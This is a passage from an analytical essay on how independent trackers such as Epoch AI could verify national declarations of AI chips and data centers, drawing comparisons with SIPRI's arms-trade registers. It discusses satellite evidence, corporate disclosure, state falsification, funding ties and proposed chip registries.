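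Scher and colleagues based these ratings on judgement, not trials. The ratings fit the evidence on images fairly well, since Epoch AI's hub is much better at finding large campuses than small halls. The rating for black market monitoring is harder to accept. Three research groups have estimated the number of smuggled chips, but none could say where most of them were, which an inspector would need to know. Scher and colleagues' own estimate of 100,000 to 1 million H100s smuggled into China is too wide to show whether a declaration had left out a few thousand.

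Inspectors would start with the largest sites, covering clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest would take up to two years. Inspectors would also use power consumption to search for sites. Aluminium smelters, for example, use as much electricity as large data centers, so they might visit every smelter to make sure nobody had converted one into a data center.

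Independent trackers could begin preparatory work before any agreement exists. Scher and colleagues list pilot projects that use open sources and satellite data among the steps governments and funders could take now. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification.

A tracker's findings could also have consequences under an agreement with inspections. A satellite image could lead to a visit, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In the arms trade, nobody has the right to go and look when SIPRI finds that a government has left aircraft out of its report.

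### If companies stopped disclosing

Stock exchange rules require listed companies to report their revenue, but companies volunteer much of the information trackers use, such as executives' remarks about which chips are selling.

AMD discloses less than Nvidia, and the rough estimate of its AI chip sales in one quarter varied by a factor of three, compared with about 25% for Nvidia's first Blackwell chips. If Nvidia, the world's largest supplier, disclosed as little as AMD, the count of its chips could become much less certain.

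Epoch AI's estimates of who owns chips, of the chips in each data center and of its hub's coverage would become less reliable, because they all use the sales figures. An error in those figures would affect all three estimates, so comparing them might not reveal it. Researchers would also lose company statements, their best means of finding mistakes, such as the one from Amazon that showed its chips had been overestimated.

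Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power. Trackers depend on outside analysts for figures on Huawei's output, so a growing share of China's stock comes from companies that foreign regulators can't require to disclose anything. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but that is still enough to matter in a Chinese declaration.

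ChinaTalk expects that Chinese chip designers planning to go public will reveal more about their revenue and shipments in their prospectuses. These disclosures would help trackers only as long as the government allowed them.

### If states supplied false data

A government that expects outsiders to check its declaration has a reason to influence the information they use, and some ways of doing so would take little effort. For example, if the published rate for occupied racks at Horinger had been 50 per cent, Epoch AI's estimate for the site would have been about a third lower, even with no physical change there. A state could also change its customs statistics, or have a company give analysts a low production figure.

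Satellite images taken by foreign companies are harder for a state to manipulate than its own statistics. Dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case might fool one inspection, but to hide a 170 MW campus from satellites, a government would have to bury the campus's cooling equipment or build something else around it.

Trackers can keep their estimates independent by publishing them before the state makes its declaration and by listing the source of every input, so that users can repeat the calculation without the state's figures. Mirror records also help, because if China falsified its records of imports from Malaysia, it would need Malaysia's export records to match.

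False information could also come from a state's rivals. An American indictment is the source for half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, and the United States would probably be the other party to any agreement with China. The indictment is much better evidence than an anonymous leak, since prosecutors have to defend it in court and one defendant has pleaded guilty. But China could fairly object that part of the supposedly independent check comes from its rival's government.

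Publishing a method helps both honest critics and cheats. Anyone who reads Epoch AI's documentation learns which kinds of site Epoch tends to miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that official inspectors, who face the same dilemma, publish some of their methods so that experts can find the faults, and keep others secret so that a violator can't be sure of evading them. Independent trackers can keep less secret if they want the public to trust their figures.

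### Who pays for the trackers

Sweden's parliament founded SIPRI in 1966, and an annual grant from the Swedish government covers a substantial part of its budget. Epoch AI, an American non-profit, has relied mainly on philanthropic grants, especially from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Epoch has also done paid work for AI companies. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath, a set of math problems for testing AI models.

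Critics can use either organisation's ties to question its figures. Sweden exports arms and joined NATO in 2024, so a Russian official can dismiss SIPRI's figures as Western, as Korotchenko did. Chinese officials could say the same of Epoch AI, an American organisation whose donors worry about AI and whose customers include the American company OpenAI. OpenAI also uses the chips and data centers that Epoch AI counts. None of this is evidence that either organisation has altered a figure to please a funder.

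The best protection is letting outsiders repeat the work. Epoch AI makes this easier than SIPRI does because it publishes more of its sources and assumptions. But SIPRI has published its registers for more than half a century, which has given governments time to dispute them, while Epoch AI's count of chip sales began in January 2026.

Separate funding wouldn't make the trackers of AI chips fully independent of one another, because the field is small. Someone who had worked on Epoch AI's hub wrote the Federation of American Scientists' report, and a fellowship from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, paid for it. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the same earlier estimate of smuggling. A group in Asia or the Middle East with its own money and sources would test their figures better than another team in Washington.

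Governments could also share control of the body that checks declarations. Baker and colleagues compare inspections by the rival state with inspections by a third party. A third party has less reason to steal secrets, so a state may trust it more, but it takes longer to set up and has no intelligence service of its own. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

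### Proposals for a chip registry

Several authors have proposed an official record of AI chips, but most of the proposals are closer to the UN Register than to SIPRI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would first give each advanced chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry, then record who holds the chip as it changes hands. A 2024 report also lists a global registry of chips bound for AI supercomputers as an option, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*.

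*OHGOOD* describes an organisation dedicated to tracking chip ownership, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, and the processes it would need. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* proposes updating a registry each time a chip is sold, damaged or retired, and notes that manufacturers already mark chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The number has to be on the chip itself because smugglers can move the labels on servers, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

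Asterisk suggests that a government agency would be the most plausible keeper of the registry, but that an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it. The watchdog would be most like SIPRI, but SIPRI gathers its own evidence, while the registry would record what owners report. If owners left smuggled chips out of their reports, the registry would omit them too, whoever kept it. Outsiders would need a separate record, compiled from other sources, to find those chips.
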